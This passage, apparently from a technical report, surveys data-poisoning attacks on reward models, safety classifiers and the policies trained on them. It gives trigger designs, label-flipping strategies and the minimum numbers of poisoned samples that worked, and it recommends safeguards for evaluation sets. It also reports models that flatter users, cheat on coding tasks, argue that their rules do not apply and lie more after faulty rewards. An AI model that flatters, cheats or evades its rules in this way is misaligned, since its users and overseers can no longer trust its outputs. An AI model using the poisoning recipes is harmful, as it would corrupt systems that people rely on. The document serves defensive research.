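A judge's test score can also be inflated because its training data contains questions from the test, a problem called contamination. This usually happens by accident. RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, checks whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. It was built largely from existing prompts, and *RewardBench* (2024) lists contamination among the benchmark's possible weaknesses.

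The RewardBench team warned the developers of the Skywork reward models that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), RewardBench had taken questions from older tests, some of which had borrowed prompts from popular training datasets such as Alpaca. The developers removed the suspect prompts and retrained their models on the remaining 77,000 pairs. RewardBench's checking program, which looks for long shared runs of text, still matched 460 of the benchmark's prompts in the revised dataset, though some of these matches may be stock phrases.

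Later sources treat this as a general problem. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) says that many reward model benchmarks share it, including RewardBench and RM-Bench. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports overlap between the preference dataset UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, and between WildChat and several safety evaluations.

The WildChat overlap matters for safety classifiers because developers often use WildChat as a source of harmless prompts. If they label all of it "harmless" without checking, harmful test questions could enter the training set with false labels. The classifier would then learn to pass prompts that it should block in the evaluation.

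Developers can search for overlap between training prompts and benchmarks before training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared 12,999 training prompts with five benchmarks and removed 27. It removed exact matches and prompts that shared both a run of words and a specific detail, such as a name or a quoted title, with a test question. Requiring a shared detail keeps the search from removing every prompt that happens to contain a common phrase.

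Such a search can miss reworded questions. The RLHF textbook describes models trained on math problems that differed from test problems only in their numbers. A high score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound, or that the dataset behind it is clean.

### Keeping an evaluation set trustworthy

The following procedure suits both preference pairs and examples for a safety classifier.

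1. **Separate custody.** Give the evaluation set its own owner, storage and passwords. Nobody who can edit the training data should have permission to edit the test. The training team submits a judge and receives its scores without seeing the questions. A single bribed employee or stolen password can then corrupt the judge or the test, but not both. Keep the examples that set the threshold, the reference set for defenses and the final test apart, so that one bad file does not affect all three.

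2. **Fresh items.** Write new questions after the training data is final, and do not take them from the same source. Where this is too expensive, choose recent benchmarks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used only those released no more than a month before its base model, which left little time for the questions to leak into the training data. Replace some questions in each round, but keep enough old ones to compare successive judges, and search for overlap whenever either dataset changes.

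3. **Double labelling.** Have two people label each item independently, and let a trusted expert settle disagreements. Suppose two of 20 annotators are working for an attacker. With one label per item, they control 10% of the set. With two randomly assigned annotators per item, both labels come from the attackers only about 0.5% of the time, and any other false label shows up as a disagreement. If one of the labels comes from a language model, it should not be the model that generated the training data, because the two labels could contain the same errors.

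4. **A record of changes.** Store a hash of every version, and keep a log that shows who changed each item, why, and who approved it. The people who edit the set should not have permission to edit the log. After each change, run an old judge that nobody has altered on both versions of the set. Any difference in its score must come from the set, and the owner should be able to trace it to particular entries in the log.

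5. **A check of the threshold.** Have an expert read every supposedly harmless example that scores above the threshold. With 5,000 examples and a 1% limit, there are only 50 to read, and they are where harmful text with a false label is most likely to be.

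## How a poisoned judge changes the models trained on it

Developers train a policy on a judge's scores, not on the data used to train the judge, so a false preference can reach the policy only through answers the policy writes during training. The error does no harm if the policy never writes the kind of answer the judge overrates, but training can make such answers common if the policy writes them occasionally.

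### From a wrong score to a changed policy

RLHF raises the policy's average score, but a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because without one it tends to collapse into nonsense. The quantity to maximise is

average score − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training found the exact optimum, the probability of each answer would be proportional to

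starting probability × exp(score / β)

Only the gaps between a reward model's scores for the same prompt affect training, because adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Suppose that 2% of the starting model's answers to a prompt mention a certain company, and that a poisoned reward model scores those answers two points above all the others.

| β | Factor by which the odds of a mention grow | Answers that mention the company after training |
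|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | Almost 100% |

Poisoning does more damage when the penalty is weaker. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, where policies trained on poisoned preference pairs became more harmful as β, the strength of the penalty, was lowered.

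Training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never produces, however high the reward model would score it. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very unlikely answer may never be sampled. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing each time and the policy writes 100,000 answers during training, there is about a 90% chance that the reward model never scores it.

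Penalties also work only on behaviour that appears during training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks, took a model that already had a backdoor and trained it further on 200 clean tasks without the trigger. The model's task completion rate rose from 35.4% to 44.6%, but the backdoor still worked 99.7% of the time, the same as before. The misbehaviour never appeared during the clean training, so nothing discouraged it.

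Some developers use a simpler method called best-of-N. The policy writes N answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and the developers fine-tune the policy on the winners. If 2% of the policy's answers have a feature that the judge always prefers, the chance that the best of 32 has it is

1 − 0.98^32 = 48%

With only four answers per prompt, it would be 8%. Developers often repeat the process, which compounds the effect. The table's figures are for a policy that learns to reproduce the features of the winning answers exactly.

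| Answers with the feature at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 10% | 96% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Real policies change more slowly. A real judge also does not prefer the feature every time, and an answer has to beat 31 others to win, so the effect of a mild preference is far smaller than these numbers.

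### A backdoor that mostly stayed in the reward model

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr traced a backdoor from the preference data through the reward model to the policy, using Meta's open Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To poison a preference pair, they added a trigger to the end of the prompt and reversed the label, so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred. They tested each reward model on about 2,200 unseen pairs, with and without the trigger.

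| Poisoning rate | 7B accuracy without the trigger | 7B accuracy with the trigger | 13B accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

A reward model that ranks 73% of pairs correctly would score 27% if the trigger reversed all its choices. The reversal was nearly complete with 5% of the data poisoned and about two-thirds complete with 0.5%. Accuracy without the trigger did not reveal the attack at any poisoning rate. Choosing the most harmful conversations to poison worked about as well as choosing at random.

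Rando and Tramèr then trained policies of both sizes against the 7B reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They gave each policy 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score the answers. The trigger made the policies clearly more harmful only when at least 5% of the data, about 2,100 pairs, was poisoned. The larger policy was no more resistant than the smaller one.

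Two changes lowered the required poisoning rate to 3%. One was training the policy for two epochs (passes through the prompts) instead of one. The other was poisoning only the most harmful conversations about murder, though the resulting backdoor worked poorly on other harmful topics.

Part of the gap between 0.5% and 5% exists because 0.5% poisoning only partly reverses the reward model's preferences. The model still ranks the harmless answer higher in 42.5% of pairs with the trigger, so it gives the policy a weak and inconsistent training signal.

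The policy also gets few chances to learn to give harmful answers when it sees the trigger. Rando and Tramèr reused the reward model's prompts to train the policy, so at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only 212 of about 42,500 training prompts contained the trigger. If a policy gives harmful answers 2% of the time, it would give about four to those prompts in one epoch. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it would give about 43. The reward model also rewards harmless answers on tens of thousands of ordinary prompts, and this can teach the policy to answer harmlessly on prompts with the trigger too.

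Two epochs at a 3% poisoning rate produced a weaker backdoor than one epoch at 5%, even though the policy saw more prompts with the trigger (about 2,550 versus 2,100). This suggests that the quality of the reward signal matters more than how often the policy sees the trigger.

Reinforcement learning made it harder for a backdoor to reach the policy, but when it did, the policy gave harmful answers even on topics that the poisoned data did not cover. Fine-tuning a model directly on the poisoned conversations, without reinforcement learning, produced no such general backdoor.

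The policies' answers to ordinary prompts remained harmless on average, but in several published examples, the policies trained with 10% poisoning answered such prompts with only an ellipsis. A harmlessness score would not reveal this problem, because an ellipsis is harmless, but reading the answers would.

The attack depends on the developer using the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy. If the policy's prompts come from another source, the trigger may never appear in them, and the policy has no direct way to learn the backdoor. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checked the labels, and they used existing answers written by other models. They think a 5% poisoning rate may be impractical for a real attacker.

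### Repeated best-of-N training

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) had more success with less poison in *Best-of-Venom*. They tried to make a policy mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative tone. The attack had no trigger. They ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six subjects, two tones and two datasets.

The team added 2,000 preference pairs to one dataset, for a poisoning rate of 4.6%, and 3,500 to the other, for a rate of 1%. For most of these pairs, a language model rewrote a good answer to mention the subject, and the team labelled the result as the preferred answer. Other pairs taught the reward model to penalise mentions in the wrong tone. The team also added the poisoned answers to the data used to fine-tune the policy before best-of-N training. They made up 2.3% and 5.1% of that fine-tuning data.

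On average, the poisoned reward models scored an answer with the subject higher than the dataset's preferred answer 88% of the time on one dataset and 90% on the other. Clean reward models did so 22% and 65% of the time. Poisoning did not change accuracy on ordinary pairs.

The policy, an 11-billion-parameter model, then went through three rounds of best-of-32. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if mentions in the intended tone kept increasing and reached at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks with a positive tone, the policy mentioned the subject favourably in answer to at least 95% of the test prompts. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and five of the attacks with a negative tone ended at 3% or less.

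The starting rate mattered, as the calculation for best-of-32 predicts. Attacks always succeeded when the fine-tuned policy already mentioned the subject in the intended tone more than 5.3% of the time. At that rate, a group of 32 answers contains at least one such mention about 82% of the time. With one exception, attacks failed when the reward model chose the answer with the subject over the dataset's preferred answer less than 82.8% of the time.

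Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that someone who could poison only the reward model would probably need to choose a subject that the clean policy already mentions often. The exact thresholds come from 24 attacks on one policy and may differ for other models. The most successful attacks would also be easy to notice, because the policies mentioned the subject even when it was irrelevant to the question.

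### Longer answers from a small shift in preference

The RankPoison attack teaches the policy a behavior that is easier to learn. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make answers longer, which raises the cost of running a model. They flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, without changing any text.

RankPoison considers only pairs in which the shorter answer won. It keeps the pairs whose answers get the most similar scores from a clean reward model, so that flipping the label does little harm to safety. It then flips the labels of the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length. The comparison attack flipped the same number of labels at random among pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

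| | Clean data | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the reward model prefers the longer answer | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Prompts on which the answer is longer than the clean policy's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison removed the reward model's mild preference for short answers without giving it a strong one for long answers, yet the policy's answers grew by 36%. The reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell by only one percentage point.

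The same approach worked for exclamation marks, raising their rate in the policy's answers from 1.7% to 76%. Training the policy for longer increased the damage. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the entire dataset and flip any label, which a contractor usually can't do. A later method had similar effects with fewer flips, as the section on preference data explained.

### Why some damage passes on more easily

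| | Rando and Tramèr | Baumgärtner and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that the judge overrates | Harmful answers after a trigger | Mentions of a subject in a chosen tone | Longer answers |
| Prompts on which it does so | Only those with the trigger | All | All |
| How often the policy shows the behaviour before training on the scores | Rarely | More often, because the fine-tuning examples also taught it | Always to some degree, since every answer has a length |
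| Training method | PPO, usually for one epoch | Three rounds of best-of-32 | PPO for one epoch |
| Poisoning rate | 5%, or 3% in two variants | 1% or 4.6% | 5% |
| Sign of success | A clean reward model finds the answers more harmful | Mentions keep increasing and reach at least 10% | Answers are longer than a clean policy's |

A poisoned judge easily damages the policy trained on it when the policy already shows the bad behaviour, the judge rewards it on every prompt, and training selects strongly for high scores. A hidden backdoor meets none of these conditions at first. Because the attacker wants the behaviour to be rare, training has few chances to reinforce it.

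Developers can't rely on this protection against attacks that don't use a trigger. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the policy almost never gave the target answer before the attack, but nearly always did afterwards.

The studies also use different standards for success. An attack on length has succeeded if the policy's answers become a third longer, but if a third of its answers after a trigger are harmful, an average over all the answers may show only a moderate decline. The poisoning rates in the table therefore do not show whether PPO or best-of-N is more vulnerable.

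### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the preference pairs themselves, which removes the main obstacle to Rando and Tramèr's attack. The harmful answer is already in the dataset, so DPO can make it more likely even if the policy would never have written it.

Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked DPO with the same dataset and kind of backdoor. Their abstract compares a poisoning rate of 0.5% for DPO with at least 4% for PPO, but the 0.5% figure depends on which pairs the attacker chooses. They first trained a policy on clean data, found the pairs on which it most strongly preferred the correct answer, and reversed those. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the poisoned policy's answers from 1 to 5.

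| Poisoning rate | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen with a clean policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

These results are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters after five epochs. Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the pairs had about the same effect as poisoning a random 4%. With random pairs, DPO needed about as much poisoned data as PPO.

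The attacker also needs to know which model the developer will train, because the best pairs for Llama 2 overlapped very little with those for Mistral and Gemma. Attacks without a trigger remained difficult. Even with well-chosen pairs, an attacker had to reverse 25% of the labels to match the effect of reversing 50% at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues thus show that DPO is easier to attack for someone with a copy of the model and the data, who is more likely to be an insider than an ordinary annotator.

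The same attack affects some models far more than others. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 open models with DPO. In one experiment, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make a model mention a company or political topic. The trigger increased mentions by an average of 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally.

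Model size did not explain the difference. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Results also varied between targets. The rate at which Llama-3-8b mentioned Donald Trump rose by 86 points, but the rate for Tesla rose by only 6. A developer can therefore infer little from a single failed attack about how the same model would respond to a different target.

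In another experiment, Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the pairs in a second dataset to make a model's answers worse in one respect. Helpfulness and obedience to instructions fell much further than truthfulness or honesty. Other algorithms that skip the reward model gave little protection. One of them, IPO, reduced the attack's average effect from 30 to 23 points, but it also changed the model's behaviour more when the trigger was absent. A variant of DPO designed for noisy labels reduced the effect by only about one point.

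Triggers could work even when they differed from the exact text in the poisoned data. Rewording a trigger weakened the attack, often severely, but did not always stop it. Fu and colleagues also added the current year to each prompt and poisoned only the pairs dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8b scored about 63 for helpfulness in the clean years and 27 in the poisoned years. It scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year had appeared in training. Fu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a cutoff date and apply it to later dates.

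In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used anger as the trigger. They attached messages expressing anger in many different ways to violent requests and reversed the labels. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B with 1% of its data poisoned gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests that came with new angry messages. When the training trigger was a single rare word instead, the figure was 48%.

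The study also compares DPO with PPO more directly than the others do. The table gives the share of harmful answers from Gemma-2B, a small Google model.

| Poisoning rate and test | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, the rare word used in training | 68% | 63% |
| 1%, new angry messages | 62% | 57% |
| 10%, the rare word used in training | 68% | 70% |
| 10%, new angry messages | 76% | 69% |
| Ordinary prompts, across these tests | 21–27% | 22–24% |

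DPO was somewhat more vulnerable in three of the four comparisons, but adding a separate reward model did not stop the attack. A rare word worked here with only 1% of the data poisoned, which seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's result. One likely reason is that Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent requests, and narrow attacks need less poisoned data. They also measured the share of harmful answers instead of an average score.

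The effect is harder to judge because the policies often gave harmful answers to ordinary prompts too, at rates from 12% to 28% across the study's DPO tests. Violent requests may also draw more harmful answers than ordinary prompts, even without a trigger. The trigger's effect is therefore smaller than the raw percentages.

### When a poisoned classifier selects training data

A safety classifier can affect another model without scoring its answers, because developers may use the classifier to remove harmful text from a dataset before training. If the classifier misses harmful text about a subject, that text stays in the dataset.

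Suppose a developer filters a million documents. Of these, 20,000 are harmful, including 1,000 about one dangerous subject. A sound classifier that catches 95% of harmful text leaves 50 documents on that subject in the dataset. A poisoned classifier that passes everything on that subject, but still catches 95% of other harmful text, leaves all 1,000, or 20 times as many. The total number of harmful documents removed falls only from 19,000 to 18,050, which the developer could easily attribute to the mix of documents.

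A classifier that wrongly flags a harmless subject removes text about it from the dataset, so the next model learns little about that subject. No user sees a refusal, because the filtering happens before the model is trained.

The evidence for this route is thin because none of the experiments in this section poisoned a safety classifier and then trained another model on the data it selected. Best-of-N is the closest parallel, because the policy is trained on the answers the reward model picks. But best-of-32 keeps only one of every 32 answers, so one round can make a rare feature up to 32 times as common. A poisoned filter that removes 2% of a dataset can let in examples it should have removed, but it can raise the share of anything it keeps by a factor of only about 1.02.

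Baumgärtner and colleagues also had a clean reward model choose among answers written by their poisoned policies. When the policies had only been fine-tuned or gone through one round of best-of-N, it seldom chose answers with the attacker's subject, even though some were available. Once most of the answers contained the subject, it chose them too. This suggests that a clean filter can keep out a moderate amount of poisoned data, which is one argument for separating the sources of training data, a defense that a later section covers.

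### How far wrong rewards spread without an attacker

Commercial developers have accidentally trained models on faulty rewards, and these cases show the same transfer on a much larger scale. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

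The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combines several rewards with different weights, and it believes the changes in this update together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. A small signal can have this effect without being wrong about most answers. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main reward but four points higher on user ratings. The honest answer wins by half a point if the ratings have 10% of the weight, but the flattering answer wins by a quarter of a point if they have 25%.

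OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' response. That response was a poor check on the reward because the reward also came from users. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started.

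The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Still, the case shows that ordinary users can unintentionally shift a widely used model's behaviour, and that a reward signal can do harm even if each change in an update looked beneficial when tested separately.

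A reward meant for one setting can affect a model's behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward favoured answers that mentioned these creatures over other answers to the same problem.

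OpenAI gave the reward that encouraged goblin mentions only when the model's Nerdy personality was switched on, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some of the model's answers became training examples for later models, which spread the habit further. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy personality. Correcting a poisoned judge likewise does not remove the damage from models or datasets that its scores have already shaped.

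In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether prior safety training limits the spread. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, to follow a written constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking those rules.

One experiment penalised a model for answering harmful requests in plain form but rewarded it for answering the same requests turned into maths problems. Without the constitution training, the model's rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With it, the rate reached 60% after 60 steps, and by 120 steps the two rates were about equal. When the team also rewarded the model for following the constitution on some other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

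Constitution training changed how the models reasoned more than what they did. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with this training argued that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Reminding the models of their constitution did not restore their refusals.

The harmful behaviour spread less widely than the goblins. It increased somewhat when the team disguised requests as computer code, but barely when the team put them in a story or asked them plainly. The penalty for answering plain requests probably taught the model when not to comply, whereas OpenAI describes no penalty for goblins outside the Nerdy personality. Rewarding a behaviour in one context and penalising it in others can also help an attacker hide a backdoor, because honest labels on ordinary prompts teach the policy to behave well whenever the trigger is missing.

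This training made the models behave worse on some unrelated tests. Every model took harmful actions more often in simulated workplace scenarios. The original model also lied more often, while the models with constitution training lied at nearly the same rate as before.

A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. On one set of tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with constitution training also learned to cheat. But on short written tasks unlike those in training, the models with constitution training cheated about half as often as the original model.

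Khursheed and colleagues deliberately built the false reward into the training, and half of each batch in their first experiment contained the trigger, compared with at most 10% in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. The results therefore describe what happens when a judge is thoroughly corrupted and the policy is often trained on prompts that the judge gets wrong. They don't show what a few hundred poisoned labels would achieve. They also come from a single model, which the team adapted by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.

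## Estimating how many poisoned samples do damage

Most studies report a poisoning rate, but the same rate can mean very different amounts of work for an attacker. Poisoning 0.1% of the data takes 30 samples in a dataset of 30,000 and 3,000 in a dataset of three million. Developers can make an attack harder by adding clean data if the damage depends on the share of poisoned samples, but this gives little protection if the damage depends on their number.

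### A few dozen samples can plant a backdoor

Bowers and colleagues tested this on a classifier for biological threats. They built it by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. To each training set they added 0, 8, 16 or 32 harmful questions that contained a trigger and were labeled "harmless", and they ran every combination three times.

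With 32 poisoned samples, the classifiers labeled nearly all the harmful test questions that contained the trigger as safe, at every training set size tested. Those 32 samples were 0.4% of the smallest set and 0.1% of the largest. If an attack needed a fixed 0.4% of the data, the largest set would have required about 132 poisoned samples. Tests of the classifiers' general robustness did not always reveal the damage.

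The result shows that 32 poisoned samples were enough, but the minimum could still have risen between the smallest set and the largest without exceeding 32. The sizes also differed only by a factor of four. When the classifier had to learn a finer distinction, the attack took 256 poisoned samples.

The team repeated the experiment with an internal Anthropic dataset and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. With 32 poisoned samples, the classifier let through 67 of 100 harmful inputs that contained the trigger, and with 128 it let through all 100. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

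Evidence from language models covers a much wider range of dataset sizes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a very large body of general text. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, generally giving larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

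Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers train judges. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the success rate exceeded 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, mattered more than the hundredfold difference in data. On the smallest dataset, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

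They also looked for formulas that fit their results. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they taught to answer harmful requests after a trigger, the formula is

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned samples. For a success rate of 80%, it gives k = 30 when n is 1,000 and k = 34 when n is 100,000. The trend is more reliable than the exact values. A similar formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 32 to 37 samples, where the experiments needed 50 to 90.

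Clean data probably has a weak effect because it almost never contains the trigger, so clean samples neither encourage nor discourage what the attacker wants. Similarly, honest comparisons of other answers did little to oppose the 40 pairs that named a small company. This reasoning applies best when the poison is spread throughout training. When all of it came at the start, a long run of clean fine-tuning eventually removed the backdoor.

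### The number depends on what the model has to learn

The number of poisoned samples needed to do damage depends on the attack. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent to upload a user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data had no consistent relationship with success.

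One possible reason for the high number is that each poisoned conversation had a clean counterpart, identical except for the date and the malicious command, so the agent had to learn that a single detail changed the correct action. Chance also mattered, since four runs with the same mix of data ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

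Clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored agents misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder attack, in which poisoned pretraining text had to make a model run a malicious command even after it was trained on clean data to work as an agent. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the text, a four-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of the test prompts, compared with 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents. These are single runs, but they show that enough poisoned documents to make a model produce gibberish right after pretraining may be far too few to make it perform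 a complex action after further training.

### Broad damage depends more on the share

An attacker who wants to lower a judge's overall quality, or reverse a common preference, has to outweigh honest examples. In the 40,000-pair example, reversing the preference for concise answers took more than 10,000 flips. With 400,000 pairs, it would take more than 100,000.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predicted clean text after training on partly corrupted text. The loss of quality was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoning rate:

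loss of quality ≈ C × (poisoning rate)^a

Both C and a changed with model size and training length, so a developer cannot assume that a result from a small model applies to a large one. The experiment supports using the share of poisoned samples to predict broad damage, but it did not directly compare the effects of share and number, so it doesn't prove that the number is irrelevant.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

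In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally learned harmful answers and political bias faster. They also tended to learn a backdoor faster, but that result could have been due to chance. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, perhaps because its smallest model was unusually vulnerable.

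Hu and colleagues later found that model size had a stronger effect on a backdoor attack. They trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. With their most effective trigger, and again with 32 attempts allowed at each prompt, the attack worked on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest.

There is less evidence for judges. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference in vulnerability between reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Fu and colleagues found that the vulnerability of policies did not rise steadily with size. Developers should not assume that a larger judge is safer, but they can't yet predict how much more vulnerable it would be.

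### Does the share matter more in reinforcement learning?

Rando and Tramèr suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. They base this on one comparison, in which two passes through data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass through data with 5%.

This does not refute the constant-count rule. The two passes repeated the same 1,280 or so prompts, so the weaker attack had fewer distinct poisoned pairs as well as a smaller share. The dataset was the same size throughout the study, so the number and share of poisoned pairs rose together. A better test would keep the same poisoned pairs and double the clean data.

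The share should still matter at this stage when the policy trains on only a sample of the available prompts. Suppose a developer draws 20,000 prompts at random from a pool of 40,000, of which 2,000 contain the trigger. The policy will train on about 1,000 of those 2,000. If the developer adds 40,000 clean prompts to the pool and still draws 20,000, that number falls to about 500. The reward model trains on every pair, so it would still train on all 2,000.

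A model can also learn a false preference without fully acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO with 10% poisoned pairs taught models to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference only partly affected the answers the models wrote for new prompts.

### What mathematical bounds can tell a defender

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many preference pairs an attacker must add to produce a chosen policy. For RLHF with a penalty on drift, one of their upper bounds, simplified here to single answers, is

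pairs needed ≤ (λ × w² + 2 × n × w) / 0.28

Here n is the number of clean pairs, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights in the reward model. The length w measures how large the reward model's weights must be to produce the attacker's policy. w is larger when that policy is far from the starting policy or when the penalty on drift is strong. The constant 0.28 comes from the Bradley-Terry formula.

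With λ = 1 and w = 1, four poisoned pairs are enough if there is no clean data. With 40,000 clean pairs, the upper bound is about 287,000 poisoned pairs. That number is always sufficient under the theory's assumptions, but a real attack may need far fewer.

They also give a lower bound for DPO. Ignoring the attacker's tolerance for small errors, it is roughly

pairs needed ≥ λ × d² / 0.28 − n

where d is the distance between the weights of the starting policy and those of the target. The bound subtracts the clean pairs because they might already favour the attacker's goal. With λ = 1 and 40,000 clean pairs, it is above zero only if d is greater than about 106. For many realistic attacks, it would therefore rule nothing out.

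These bounds assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the attacker knows everything about the training and can create a pair with any desired difference in features. They also assume that the attacker wants to determine the whole policy, so all the clean data can counteract the poison. That makes the bounds more relevant to broad damage than to backdoors. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting policy. But they compare a lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for RLHF, so their conclusion does not contradict experiments in which DPO was easier to attack.

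### Comparing the experiments

The table brings together the main results for judges, policies and evaluation sets. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Study and model | Attacker's access | Poisoned samples | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues, safety classifier | Adds samples with false labels | 32 | 0.1–0.4% | Passes nearly all harmful questions with the trigger |
| Bowers and colleagues, internal classifier | Adds samples with false labels | 32 or 128 | – | Passes 67 or 100 of 100 harmful inputs with the trigger |
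| Huang and colleagues, safety classifier | Submits 18 jailbreaks | About 60 | 1% | Passes up to 96% of general harmful requests with a chosen concept |
| Huang and colleagues, safety classifier | Submits 18 jailbreaks | About 60 | 1% | Flags up to 100% of harmless questions in a chosen format |
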